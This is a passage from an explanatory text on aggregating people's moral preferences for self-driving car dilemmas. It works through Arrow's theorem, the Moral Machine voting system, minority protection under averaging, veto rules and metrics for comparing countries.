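With only two options, majority rule works well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority rule is the only rule that handles every possible set of votes, counts voters equally, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when somebody changes their mind. But even if a car can only stay or swerve in each dilemma, majority rule could still produce a cycle across several dilemmas. The car might spare a child rather than two adults, two adults rather than a pregnant woman, and a pregnant woman rather than a child.

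The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He set five conditions for turning people's rankings into a collective one:

- The method works whatever rankings people submit.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
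- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting breaks the second. The *Borda count* breaks the fifth. It gives an option no points each time someone ranks it last, one point each time someone ranks it second to last, two for the next place up, and so on. Adler's Unanimity Rule avoids the contradiction by leaving some options incomparable, but a car still has to choose between them.

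One way around Arrow's impossibility theorem is to assume that people's preferences follow some pattern, so that the method never has to handle the difficult cases. Another is to use how strongly people prefer one option to another. Arrow rejected this because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of one person's preference with another's. The best-known voting system for self-driving cars uses both approaches.

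### Letting models vote

Ordinary elections also require voters to consider the actual options, and there is no time for a vote when a car's brakes are failing. Greene and colleagues asked whether ethical principles could enter a group decision as the preferences of an extra "dummy" agent, or whether the principles needed separate treatment. They leaned towards separate treatment, with a procedure that would stop people's preferences from overriding the principles.

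Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that software could learn how different people judge moral cases, and that "our models of multiple people's moral values" could then vote on the options in place of the people themselves. They thought the result might be morally better than any individual's judgement, because people's idiosyncratic mistakes would be "washed out in the aggregate".

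Condorcet also showed when this works. If there is a correct answer and 101 people each have an independent 60 per cent chance of finding it, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person's chance falls to 40 per cent, that figure drops to about 2 per cent. Voting therefore removes mistakes that differ from person to person but strengthens the effect of a prejudice that most people share. A larger sample wouldn't remove the effects of question wording or order.

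### A system in four steps

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a working version in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used 18,254,285 decisions by 1,303,778 players of the Moral Machine, about 14 each, to learn a preference vector for every player. They then averaged these vectors into one. When a car meets a dilemma, it scores each option with the averaged vector and takes the highest-scoring one.

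The software averages the 1.3 million models in advance because a car with a split second to act can't run them all. Noothigattu and colleagues intend the system only for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and the law doesn't resolve.

Each vector has 23 weights. One is for each of the game's 20 characters, and the other three are for the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

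To learn the weights, the software needs an assumption about how they produce a player's answers. People don't always answer the same question in the same way, so the *Thurstone–Mosteller model* treats each answer as partly random. An option $x$ has an average value $\mu_x$ for the voter, found by multiplying each of its features by the voter's weight for that feature and adding up the results. Each time the voter considers the option, its value to them, or *utility*, is a random draw from a bell curve centred on that average:

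$$U_x \sim N\left(\mu_x, \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad \mu_x = \beta \cdot x$$

Here $\beta$ is the voter's preference vector and ½ is the variance, which measures how widely the draws spread. The voter prefers whichever option gets the higher draw. The difference between two independent draws has a variance of ½ + ½ = 1, so the probability of preferring option *a* to option *b* is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi(\mu_a - \mu_b)$$

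where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A lead of one point makes the probability 84 per cent, and a lead of two makes it 98 per cent. The software looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers as probable as possible.

### Two features and three voters

Suppose the software counts only how many people would die and how many of them are children. Staying on course would kill three adults, and swerving left would kill one adult and one child. Three voters have these invented weights, which are negative because deaths count against an option.

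| Voter | Each death | Extra for a child | Score for staying | Score for swerving left | Chance of preferring left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | −1.2 | −0.2 | −3.6 | −2.6 | 84% |
| Emil | −1.0 | −0.3 | −3.0 | −2.3 | 76% |
| Farah | −0.2 | −2.5 | −0.6 | −2.9 | 1% |
| Average vector | −0.8 | −1.0 | −2.4 | −2.6 | 42% |

Dina's score for swerving left, for example, is 2 × −1.2 for the two deaths plus −0.2 for the child. Dina and Emil care mostly about the number of deaths, while Farah cares mostly about children. With the averaged weights, staying scores −2.4 and swerving left scores −2.6, so the car stays on course and kills the three adults.

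### Why every voting rule agrees

Suppose the car could also swerve right and kill four adults, which scores −3.2 with the averaged weights. Choosing among three options normally requires an aggregation rule, and different rules can produce different winners from the same votes. Noothigattu and colleagues avoid choosing a rule by treating the averaged model as an electorate. If the model gives a ranking a probability of 36 per cent, they act as if 36 per cent of voters held it.

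The table shows the probability of each of the six rankings. Each row pairs a ranking that puts staying above swerving left with the ranking you get by swapping those two options.

| Stay above left | Share | Left above stay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, left, right | 36% | Left, stay, right | 27% |
| Stay, right, left | 16% | Left, right, stay | 10% |
| Right, stay, left | 6% | Right, left, stay | 5% |

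In every row, the ranking that places staying above swerving left has at least as much support as its partner. Noothigattu and colleagues call this *swap dominance*, and say that staying swap-dominates swerving left. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, an option swap-dominates any option with a lower average utility. This is because each option's utility varies randomly around its average, independently of the others and with the same spread. If one of two options has a high utility and the other a low one, the high utility more probably belongs to the option with the higher average.

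Their Theorem 4.1 states that the option with the highest average utility wins outright or ties for first place under any aggregation rule that is *anonymous*, *neutral* and *monotonic*. An anonymous rule ignores who cast which vote, and a neutral rule treats all options alike. Under a monotonic rule, a winning option still wins if voters move it up their rankings.

Suppose a neutral and monotonic rule chose swerving left and rejected staying. Now suppose that, in each row of the table, the voters who give staying its surplus (36 − 27 = 9 per cent in the first row) exchange the two options. Swerving left moves up and staying moves down, so by monotonicity the rule must still choose left and reject staying. But the new votes are the old ones with the two names exchanged, so by neutrality the rule must choose staying and reject left, which is a contradiction.

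The theorem covers most familiar voting rules, including the Borda count and *plurality*, in which the option with the most first places wins. A designer therefore doesn't have to justify choosing one of these rules over another. The car can also calculate each option's score and pick the highest, without counting votes.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that the Borda count gives *stable* choices under this model, meaning that the car's choice stays the same if an option it didn't choose becomes unavailable. Without the model, the Borda count can be unstable. In one of their examples, half the voters rank five options *x, u, v, y, w* and the other half rank them *y, w, x, u, v*. With one voter from each half, *x* beats *y* by 6 points to 5. If *u* and *v* become unavailable, *y* beats *x* by 3 points to 2, although every voter still ranks the remaining options in the same order.

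### How much of this comes from the model

The theorem applies to the averaged model, which can differ from the voters themselves. If they followed their average utilities, Dina and Emil would rank left first, then stay, then right, and Farah would rank stay first, then right, then left. The table compares the winners.

| Rule | The three voters | The averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| Most first places | Left | Stay |
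| Beats each other option by majority | Left | Stay |
| Borda count | Tie between left and stay | Stay |
| Fewest last places | Stay | Stay |

The choice of rule matters a great deal when the rule is applied to the actual voters. It stops mattering only after averaging has replaced them with one imaginary voter whose preferences vary at random. This voter can't produce a majority cycle, because the options can always be ranked by their average utilities.

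*Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012) describes the usual assumption behind such models: every option has one true value, and people's rankings differ because of independent random noise. That would make sense if voters were all estimating the same quantity, such as the weight of an ox. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues object that people can legitimately disagree because they hold different values. Noothigattu and colleagues allow for those differences by learning a separate vector for each voter, but the averaged model treats any remaining disagreement as noise.

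The averaging also has to compare how strongly different people feel, which Arrow thought was impossible. In this model, though, a larger weight only means more consistent answers. Farah's −2.5 for a child implies that she would choose to stay in about 99 out of 100 such cases. If both her weights were half as large, she would still choose to stay in 87 out of 100, but the averaged model would now swerve left. The lives of the adults and the child therefore depend on whether Farah is 87 or 99 per cent consistent. Someone who is 87 per cent consistent would give the same answer to 14 such questions in a row about 15 per cent of the time, so 14 answers are too few to tell the difference reliably. Consistency also doesn't show how much someone cares, because a player who quickly applies a simple rule can seem to feel more strongly than one who agonises over every case.

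In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) tested whether the agreement between rules depends on swap dominance, a very demanding condition. They studied two weaker conditions. An option *majority-dominates* another if at least as many voters prefer it as prefer the other. It *position-dominates* another if at least as many voters rank it first as rank the other first, and the same holds for the top two, the top three and so on down the list. One of their examples, restated here with the car's options instead of letters, has 11 voters.

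| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Left | Stay | Right |
| 2 | Stay | Left | Right |
| 3 | Stay | Right | Left |
| 2 | Right | Left | Stay |

Swerving left beats each of the other options by six votes to five, so it majority-dominates both. But five voters rank staying first, compared with four for left, and nine rank staying in their top two, compared with eight for left. Staying therefore position-dominates both other options. A designer who goes by majorities would have the car swerve left, while one who adds up points for each position would have it stay.

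Fioravanti and colleagues prove that this conflict disappears if utilities are independent random draws from any of several standard distributions, including the bell curve. The two kinds of dominance then give the same order, and many well-known rules choose the same option. They see this agreement as a justification for that option. It also shows that the 2017 result isn't limited to swap dominance or the bell curve. But the rules still give different results for the 11 voters, even though each voter has a coherent ranking. The agreement comes from the assumed distributions, so it is a weak reason to think that the public would accept the outcome.

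Noothigattu and colleagues suggest replacing the single averaged model with a mixture of several, which could represent distinct groups of voters more faithfully. They point out that their theorem would then no longer apply, so a designer would have to choose a voting rule. Their formula is also limited because it adds up the features and has only one weight for crossing illegally, so it can't represent the view that crossing on red should count against adults but not against children.

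### How accurate is the system?

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. They used 20 voters and dilemmas with five options, each described by ten features. They used the Borda count to combine the voters' true models and find the correct winner in each dilemma, then checked how often models learned from the voters' answers gave the same winner.

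| Features | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 20 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Doubling the number of features made the task harder, and the real system has 23 features with only about 14 comparisons per voter. Increasing the number of voters from 20 to 40 raised accuracy for ten features and 30 comparisons from 84.3 to 89.3 per cent, presumably because errors in individual models partly cancelled out. With 1.3 million voters, many more errors should cancel out, but only if they are not all in the same direction.

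The researchers tested the averaging step separately by giving the software the true weights and checking how often the averaged model picked the correct winner. Accuracy rose with the number of voters, reaching 93.9 per cent.

They could test only the averaging step on the Moral Machine data. They created 3,000 test dilemmas and compared the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner from a sample of rankings produced by the players' individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. Cases like the one with Dina, Emil and Farah seem to be uncommon among the dilemmas tested.

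These figures compare one summary of the learned models with another. If the individual models were wrong, both summaries could be wrong and still agree. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million players would have chosen in the test dilemmas, so the figures don't show that the car would do what the public wants 98 per cent of the time.

The individual models are open to doubt because 14 answers can't determine 23 weights. Many different sets of weights will usually fit a player's answers perfectly. When a set does, doubling all its weights makes the same answers even more probable, so the answers alone don't limit how large the weights should be. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few for truly accurate models. In a later project with a Pittsburgh food charity, a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff judged which organisations should receive donated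 food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy.

### Learning about one person from the others

Few people will answer 100 questions about fatal crashes. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, make better use of short sessions by assuming that members of a group have something in common. Their *hierarchical Bayesian model* treats each person's weights $w_i$ as a draw from a distribution for the whole group:

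$$w_i \sim N(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

The group's average weights, $w^g$, represent its norms. $\Sigma^g$ describes how much members disagree about each feature and which opinions tend to go together. For example, a group that values babies highly probably also values pregnant women highly, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. The researchers also describe each character by more general features, such as "female" and "doctor" for a female doctor, which lets the model learn about her from other women and other doctors.

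The effect is to pull uncertain estimates towards the group. Suppose the group's average weight on sparing a child is 1.0, with a variance of 0.25 between members. One person's answers suggest a weight of 3.0, but with so few answers the variance of that estimate is 0.75. The model averages the two figures and gives the more certain one a larger share:

$$\frac{3.0/0.75 + 1.0/0.25}{1/0.75 + 1/0.25} = 1.5$$

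The more questions a person answers, the more their own figure would count. This also stops a few consistent answers from producing very large weights. The disadvantage is that someone with an unusual view will look more conventional than they are until they have answered enough questions.

Kim and colleagues tested a hierarchical model on 10,000 Moral Machine players who had each completed 13 dilemmas. The model learned from a player's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The researchers compared it with three simpler models: one gave all players the same weights for each character, another gave them all the same weights for the general features, and the third learned about each player in isolation. The hierarchical model was more accurate than all three. Its predictions also improved as the group grew from 4 players to 128, whereas those of the model that treated players in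 isolation did not.

As a further check, the researchers looked at how long 1,727 American players took to make 22,451 decisions. Players tended to answer faster when the model's probabilities favoured one choice more strongly. This suggests that the probabilities reflect how difficult people find a dilemma, though players could also answer quickly because they follow a simple rule.

Kim and colleagues leave the final decision to the method of Noothigattu and colleagues. The two fit together well because the hierarchical model improves the individual vectors, which are the least reliable part of the voting system. However, the model doesn't remove the objections to averaging those vectors.

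### Fitting one model to everybody

A designer could skip the individual models and fit a single model to everyone's answers. Mbrice and colleagues did something similar with their two raters, using the *Bradley–Terry model*, which resembles the Thurstone–Mosteller model but uses a slightly different curve. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that if the model can assign any score to each option, the resulting ranking matches the Borda count. An engineer might regard fitting such a model as routine statistics and not realise that it amounts to choosing a voting rule.

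A car has to score options that nobody has judged, so it needs a formula based on the options' features. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting one additive formula to pooled comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry model or many similar methods, can rank one option above another even when every voter prefers the other. Averaging the voters' separate weight vectors avoids this if the vectors are accurate, because an option that scores higher with every voter's weights also scores higher with the average. But averaging can still go against a majority, as it did with Dina and Emil.

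Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority's ranking where an additive formula can reproduce it. The rule fills the final ranking from the top down, considering first the options that win the most pairwise votes. It places an option only if some additive formula could rank it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule relies on each voter's own ranking fitting an additive formula, which real voters' rankings may not do.

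Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. Their software adjusts each option's score separately and looks for the smallest total adjustment that makes the scores respect unanimous and majority preferences. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the software ignores enough of them to break it, but never a unanimous one. The larger the total adjustment, the worse an additive formula fits what people want.

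The adjustments exist only for options that people have already compared, so in a new dilemma the car would rely on the formula alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second version that also penalises the formula for each preference it violates. On a set of real people's preferences unrelated to driving, this version produced about 16 per cent fewer violations than the ordinary Bradley–Terry method.

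## Whose views lose out when judgements are combined?

When the software averaged the weights of Dina, Emil and Farah, one voter outweighed two who agreed with each other. When the groups are larger, the smaller one usually loses out. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how this happens in the averaging system of Noothigattu and colleagues, first when everyone answers honestly and then when people misreport their preferences to get their way.

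### How often two groups agree

The model divides the population into a majority and a minority, with the minority making up a share $\alpha$. Everyone in a group has the same vector of preference weights and prefers whichever option scores higher under those weights.

With two features, a preference vector and the difference between two options can both be drawn as arrows on a page. If one option saves two more adults and one fewer child than another, the difference points two steps forward along the adult axis and one step back along the child axis. A person prefers the first option if this arrow lies within 90 degrees of their own vector, and otherwise the second. Each person's preference vector therefore divides the circle of possible directions in half.

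Now take two vectors at an angle $\theta$ to each other. The half-circles around them overlap except in two wedges on opposite sides of the circle, each with an angle of $\theta$. The groups disagree when the difference between the options falls in either wedge. Feffer and colleagues assume that the difference is equally likely to point in any direction, so the groups agree with probability

$$1-\frac{2\theta}{2\pi}=\frac{\pi-\theta}{\pi}$$

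Two groups always agree if their vectors point the same way, agree half the time if the vectors are 90 degrees apart, and never agree if they are 180 degrees apart. The formula also works with more than two features, because any two vectors lie in a single plane and only the part of the difference in that plane affects either group's choice.

### The minority's share of disputes

Suppose 70 per cent of people care only about saving adults and 30 per cent care only about saving children. Their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they disagree about half of all dilemmas. The average vector is (0.7, 0.3), which is 23 degrees from the majority's vector. By the formula, the car goes against the majority in 23 ÷ 180, or 13 per cent, of all dilemmas. The minority therefore wins 26 per cent of the disputes, although it makes up 30 per cent of people.

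In general, the minority wins a share $\varphi/\theta$ of disputes, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the average and the majority's vector:

$$\tan\varphi=\frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\theta}$$

The table shows the results for a minority of 30 per cent.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes the minority wins | All dilemmas that go the minority's way |
|---|---|---|---|
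| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 88% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 63% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 27% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A minority with unusual views has more disputes with the majority and wins a smaller share of them. When the two groups' vectors point in nearly opposite directions, adding the minority's mostly shortens the average instead of turning it, and the car's choices depend only on the average's direction. Even a minority of 45 per cent would win only 36 per cent of disputes if its vector were 150 degrees from the majority's.

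Averaging still serves the minority better than a majority vote on every dilemma, under which the minority would lose all disputes. A proportional share is also not always the right standard. If the minority wanted cars to spare executives before homeless people, few people would think it unfair that the minority won less than 30 per cent of the time.

### What the model leaves out

Feffer and colleagues treat each group as uniform, although members of real groups disagree with each other. They say that they did this only to keep the analysis simple, and that the problems do not disappear when views vary within groups. They also let people report their vectors directly, whereas the real system has to estimate them from about 14 answers. Real dilemmas also don't come equally from every direction. If most of them depended on a feature that the groups valued alike, disputes would be rarer than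 the formula predicts.

A more serious limitation is that the model gives every vector the same length. The vectors that Noothigattu and colleagues learned can differ in length, which is how Farah outweighed the other two. If the minority's vector in the 90-degree example were twice as long, the average would be (0.7, 0.6) and the minority would win 45 per cent of disputes. A minority whose very consistent answers give it a longer vector can therefore win more than its share.

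Demographic groups in the Moral Machine had similar preferences, so the angles between them are probably small. Averaging would then give each group close to its proportional share of influence. People with unusual views would lose out most, whatever their age or gender.

### What happens if people lie

Feffer and colleagues then treat the two groups as players in a game. Each group reports a vector, which it may falsify, and wants the car to choose as the group itself would in as many dilemmas as possible.

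The majority can make the average point in any direction it likes, whatever the minority reports. In the 90-degree example, the majority can report a weight of 0.90 on adults and −0.43 on children. The average weight on children is then 0.7 × −0.43 + 0.3 × 1, which is zero, while the average weight on adults is still positive. The majority gets the car to ignore children, as it wanted, by pretending that it would rather not save them.

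The minority has much less power. If its share is $\alpha$, it can turn the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most the angle whose sine is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is about 25 degrees for a minority of 30 per cent.

In a *pure-strategy Nash equilibrium*, each group settles on one report, and neither could do better by changing its own. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium. If it were losing any, it could switch to a report that won them all, so this wouldn't be an equilibrium. The example with the lying majority and the honest minority is already an equilibrium, and the minority can't do better by lying as well.

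Sometimes no equilibrium exists, so whatever the two groups report, at least one of them has a reason to change its report. With a minority of 30 per cent, this happens when the groups' true vectors are about 155 degrees or more apart. With a minority of 45 per cent, it happens from about 125 degrees.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group don't have to coordinate if they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. This seems doubtful in a survey of a million people, where one false answer would change almost nothing. A more realistic danger is a campaign, such as a motoring organisation telling its members how to answer. Players of the Moral Machine had little reason to lie, but they might have one if a government announced that the results would be used in every car.

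### Medians, random voters and discussion

An alternative to averaging is to take the median of each weight, which is the middle value when people's weights are put in order. Dina, Emil and Farah have weights of −1.2, −1.0 and −0.2 on each death, and −0.2, −0.3 and −2.5 on a child. The medians are −1.0 and −0.3, so the car swerves left, as Dina and Emil wanted. Farah's weight on a child could be −250 without changing the result. Under this rule, a single person can't gain by lying about their weights, but a group acting together sometimes can.

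But medians do not protect minorities. If 70 per cent of people share the same vector, every median matches that vector, and the other 30 per cent lose every dispute even when everyone is honest. The *geometric median*, the vector with the smallest total distance to everyone's vectors, has the same problem in the two-group model, and individuals can sometimes manipulate it.

Another option is to pick one person at random and use that person's vector. Nobody has a reason to lie, because their answers matter only if they are picked, and then they would want the car to follow their true views. A minority of 30 per cent also wins 30 per cent of disputes on average. The table compares the rules for the groups at 90 degrees.

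| Rule | Disputes the minority wins if all are honest | Can lying help? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each dilemma | 0% | No |
| Average vector | 26% | Yes |
| Median of each weight | 0% | Not for one person, sometimes for a group |
| Random person's vector | 30% on average | No |

The random rule does best on both tests, yet economists have long disliked it because it leaves too much to chance. If a government drew one person to decide for the whole fleet, the minority would have a 30 per cent chance of winning every dispute and a 70 per cent chance of winning none. A fresh draw for each crash would spread the wins more evenly, but some draws would pick people with appalling views. A family could then learn that their child died because the computer had randomly selected someone who would rather save a dog. Hard constraints could rule out the worst choices, but somebody would have to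 decide which choices those were.

A fleet could also use proportional voting rules, which try to give each group its share of wins over a series of decisions, for example by giving less weight to voters who have often had their way. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests such rules on the Moral Machine data, with models of whole countries as the voters. A single model trained on everyone's answers agreed with approval voting, which picks the option acceptable to the most voters, in 84 per cent of rounds. Both agreed less often with the five proportional rules, so using a proportional rule would change some of the car's choices. But whether a pedestrian lived could then depend on who had won earlier decisions, and that would be very hard to defend in court.

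Feffer and colleagues also recommend discussion alongside voting. Discussion can't guarantee the minority any particular share of disputes, but it could reduce the number of disputes. If it brought groups 150 degrees apart to within 90 degrees of each other, the share of dilemmas that went the minority's way would rise from 27 to 63 per cent by the minority's new standards. That would be progress if both sides had learned something, but the share would rise just as much if the minority had given in to pressure, and its defeat would then look like agreement.

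### Letting groups block a policy

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which policies society could accept, and leave the choice among them for later. They call this *collective consent*. Each voter scores every policy and also says which ones are acceptable. A policy can fail because too few voters accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better policy is available.

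To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues give groups of voters veto power in proportion to their size. In the basic version, a group can block a policy if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer a large enough share of the policies to it. For a group with 30 per cent of the voters, that share must be more than 70 per cent. If there are ten policies and the group finds them all unacceptable, it can block the two it likes least, because its members prefer at least eight others to each of them.

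The basic version can let through a policy that most voters reject if those voters disagree about what they would prefer. Dong and colleagues therefore favour the *Approval-Weighted Veto Core*, which compares the number of people in the blocking group with the number who accept the policy. If 30 people oppose a policy and 70 accept it, the opponents' power is 30 ÷ 70, or 43 per cent, so they could block the four policies they like least out of ten. When opponents outnumber supporters, they can always block the policy.

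A final step compares the surviving policies in pairs, giving priority to whether voters find them acceptable. If there are any policies that every voter accepts, only those remain.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on Moral Machine data from 137 countries. They treated each country as one voter, with a vector of 24 weights learned from its players' answers. They ran 60 elections, each with 100 policies whose weights they drew at random. The players had not been asked which policies they would accept, so the researchers inferred this in two ways. In half the elections, each country accepted the 20, 30 or 40 policies that scored highest with its own weights. For the other half, the researchers took 10,000 random dilemmas and picked those each country felt strongly about, meaning the gap between the two options' scores was large by that country's standards. The country accepted a policy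 if it made the same choice as the country in more than half of these dilemmas.

The table shows the support for the least popular policy that survived. The percentages are medians across the elections.

| Rule | Lowest support for a surviving policy | Elections in which a policy without majority support survived |
|---|---|---|
| Majority support only | 52% | 0 of 60 |
| Basic veto | 28% | 60 of 60 |
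| Approval-weighted veto | 61% | 0 of 60 |
| Approval-weighted veto, then pairwise comparison | 100% | 0 of 60 |

Every election had at least one policy that all 137 countries accepted, even when each country accepted only its top 20 policies. This fits the earlier finding that countries differ mainly in how strong their preferences are. It also means that the data hardly tested the protection of minorities. Requiring only majority support never let through a policy that a minority could have blocked under the basic veto. In elections about who should receive donated kidneys, with 301 individuals as voters, the same requirement let through such a policy in 37 of 60 cases.

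The unanimous support is also less impressive than it seems, because the standard is low. Under Feffer and colleagues' formula, a policy matches a country in more than half of random dilemmas whenever their vectors are less than 90 degrees apart. With 24 random weights, even the closest of 100 policies would typically be about 60 degrees from a given country's vector, and so would contradict that country in about a third of random dilemmas. Testing policies closer to countries' preferences would be more informative.

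Treating each country as one voter hides minority views within it, and gives a country with little more than 1,000 completed scenarios the same vote as the United States. Dong and colleagues assume that voters are honest, and leave open whether people could gain by lying about what they find acceptable. A regulator could still use the method to identify which voters blocked a policy.

### Looking for a middle ground

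Another approach looks for statements that people on both sides could accept. *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions* (Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues, 2022) does this for if-then rules. In its example, a robot sees a child smoking where it is forbidden. One person wants the robot to call the police about any illegal activity, while another wants it to call the parents if a child is responsible. The software narrows the first rule so that the robot calls the police only about adults. This follows the legal principle that a specific law overrides a general one.

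A similar repair could work for a car. One person might want it to swerve whenever that saves more lives, and another might want it never to swerve into someone on the pavement. Adding an exception to the first rule for people on the pavement would remove the conflict. But the person with the more specific rule then gets everything they asked for, however few people agree with them. The repair also fails if two people want opposite actions in exactly the same circumstances, because there is no exception to add.

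*On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) extends the idea to comparisons like those in the Moral Machine. Suppose Gita would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, while Hugo prefers the reverse. George and Ozaki assume that each person ranks the features of the groups by importance, in an order that isn't known. Someone might compare the number of humans first and look at the number of dogs only if both groups have the same number of humans.

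Both groups contain five humans, so Hugo may have chosen the second for its three dogs. If so, he could accept that, without the dogs, the first group of one adult and four children is at least as good as the second group of two adults and three children. Gita is already committed to this, because she preferred the first group even when the second included the dogs.

A *middle ground* is a set of statements that meets five conditions:

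- The statements are consistent with each other, and they rule out at least one possible order of importance.
- If people's original statements don't conflict, the middle ground simply combines them.
- Each statement in it is compatible with every original statement, taken one at a time.
- Each statement follows from what at least one person said.
- No stronger set of statements meets the other four conditions.

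Sometimes no compromise is possible. Suppose one person says that saving an adult is as good as saving an adult and a child, so only adults count, and another says that saving the child is as good as saving both, so only children count. Everything that follows from one view conflicts with the other, except statements that everybody would accept anyway.

There can also be several middle grounds that contradict each other. In a version of George and Ozaki's example, Gita would save a girl before a boy and a woman before a man, while Hugo would do the opposite in both cases. A middle ground can then include saving the girl and the woman before the boy and the man. This follows from Gita's two statements and is compatible with either of Hugo's alone, for instance if he ranked women first and boys second. But it contradicts his two statements together, so it is Gita's view. Another middle ground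 can include the reverse, which is Hugo's view. George and Ozaki recognise that a middle ground may oppose someone's statements as a whole, and leave a stricter condition for future work.

George and Ozaki use the Moral Machine only as a source of examples and report no results on its data. The method would work poorly with so many players, because one person's statement can rule out anything incompatible with it. Finding a middle ground could also take far too long. If people rank single features in order of importance, software can quickly check whether a middle ground exists, and with 20 kinds of character it needs to test only 40 statements. But their method for constructing one would have to consider roughly 550 billion.

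The approach works better for a small committee that wants to find out what its members disagree about. The committee can't tell from Hugo's choice whether he cared about the three dogs or the extra adult. If he cared about the adult, he would reject the proposed compromise, so the committee should ask him to compare the two groups again without the dogs.

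## How far apart are the moral preferences of two groups?

Comparing 130 countries on nine preferences each produces too many differences to discuss one by one, so researchers condense each comparison into a single number, called a *distance*. With Moral Machine data, they have used distances to find groups of countries that largely agree, to measure how far apart two countries are, and to check whether software's choices match those the public would make.

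### Four conditions for a distance

Mathematicians call a distance $d$ a *metric* if it meets four conditions for any $x$, $y$ and $z$:

- It is never negative: $d(x,y) \ge 0$.
- It is zero only when the two things are identical: $d(x,y)=0$ exactly when $x=y$.
- It is the same in both directions: $d(x,y)=d(y,x)$.
- A detour is never shorter: $d(x,z) \le d(x,y)+d(y,z)$. This is the *triangle inequality*.

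Each condition rules out a measure that might otherwise seem reasonable. Suppose country A's preference for sparing the young is 0.20 stronger than country B's, and its preference for sparing lawful pedestrians is 0.20 weaker. If we subtract B's figures from A's and add the results, we get zero, as if the countries agreed. A measure of distance therefore has to count every difference as positive, whichever country has the stronger preference.

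The angle between two preference vectors does not meet the second condition. The vectors (0.2, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.6) point in the same direction, so the angle between them is zero, even though one country's preferences are three times as strong as the other's.

The third would fail if we measured a disagreement by how bad each side thinks the other's choice is, because the two sides can give different scores. In the earlier example with three voters, Farah scored Dina's choice 2.3 points below her own, while Dina scored Farah's choice only 1.0 point below her own.

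Squared gaps violate the fourth condition, the triangle inequality. If countries B, A and C have age effects of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the squared gap from B to C is 0.09, but the squared gaps from B to A and from A to C add up to only 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. With a true metric, two countries that are both close to a third can't be far from each other, which is why it makes sense to talk about groups of countries.

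### From distances to clusters

*Euclidean distance*, the ordinary straight-line distance, meets all four conditions. To find it, square the gap on each feature, add up the squares and take the square root:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}$$

Here are two invented countries with three average marginal component effects (AMCEs) each.

| Preference for sparing | Country A | Country B | Gap | Gap squared |
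|---|---|---|---|---|
| More characters | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| The young | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Lawful pedestrians | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.09, so the distance is 0.30.

Awad and colleagues did this with nine features for every pair of countries. They first *standardised* each effect by subtracting the average across countries and dividing by the standard deviation. They then merged countries into groups using *Ward's method*, which looks at how far countries lie from the centre of their own group. At each step it makes the merger that adds least to the total of those squared distances. For groups of $m$ and $n$ countries whose centres are a distance $d$ apart, the increase is

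$$\frac{mn}{m+n}\,d^2$$

Merging two single countries that are 2 apart adds ½ × 4 = 2. Merging two groups of ten countries whose centres are also 2 apart adds 5 × 4 = 20. The method therefore tends to merge single countries with a neighbour before it merges large groups.

The researchers compared Ward's method with two alternatives, one based on the distance between the farthest members of two groups and the other on the average distance between their members. They used two standard indices of how compact and well separated the resulting groups were. Ward's method did best on one index whenever there were fewer than 20 groups. The average-distance method did best on the other when there were fewer than ten, which includes the three clusters that the team published, so the choice of method was less clear-cut than it appears from the published map.

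Ward's method would divide countries into three clusters even if they were spread evenly with no gaps between them. The groups' resemblance to cultural regions, which the method did not use, is better evidence that they are meaningful. Even when each of nine groups has to be paired with a different region, 54 per cent of countries fall in the group paired with their own region.

### Distance from the United States

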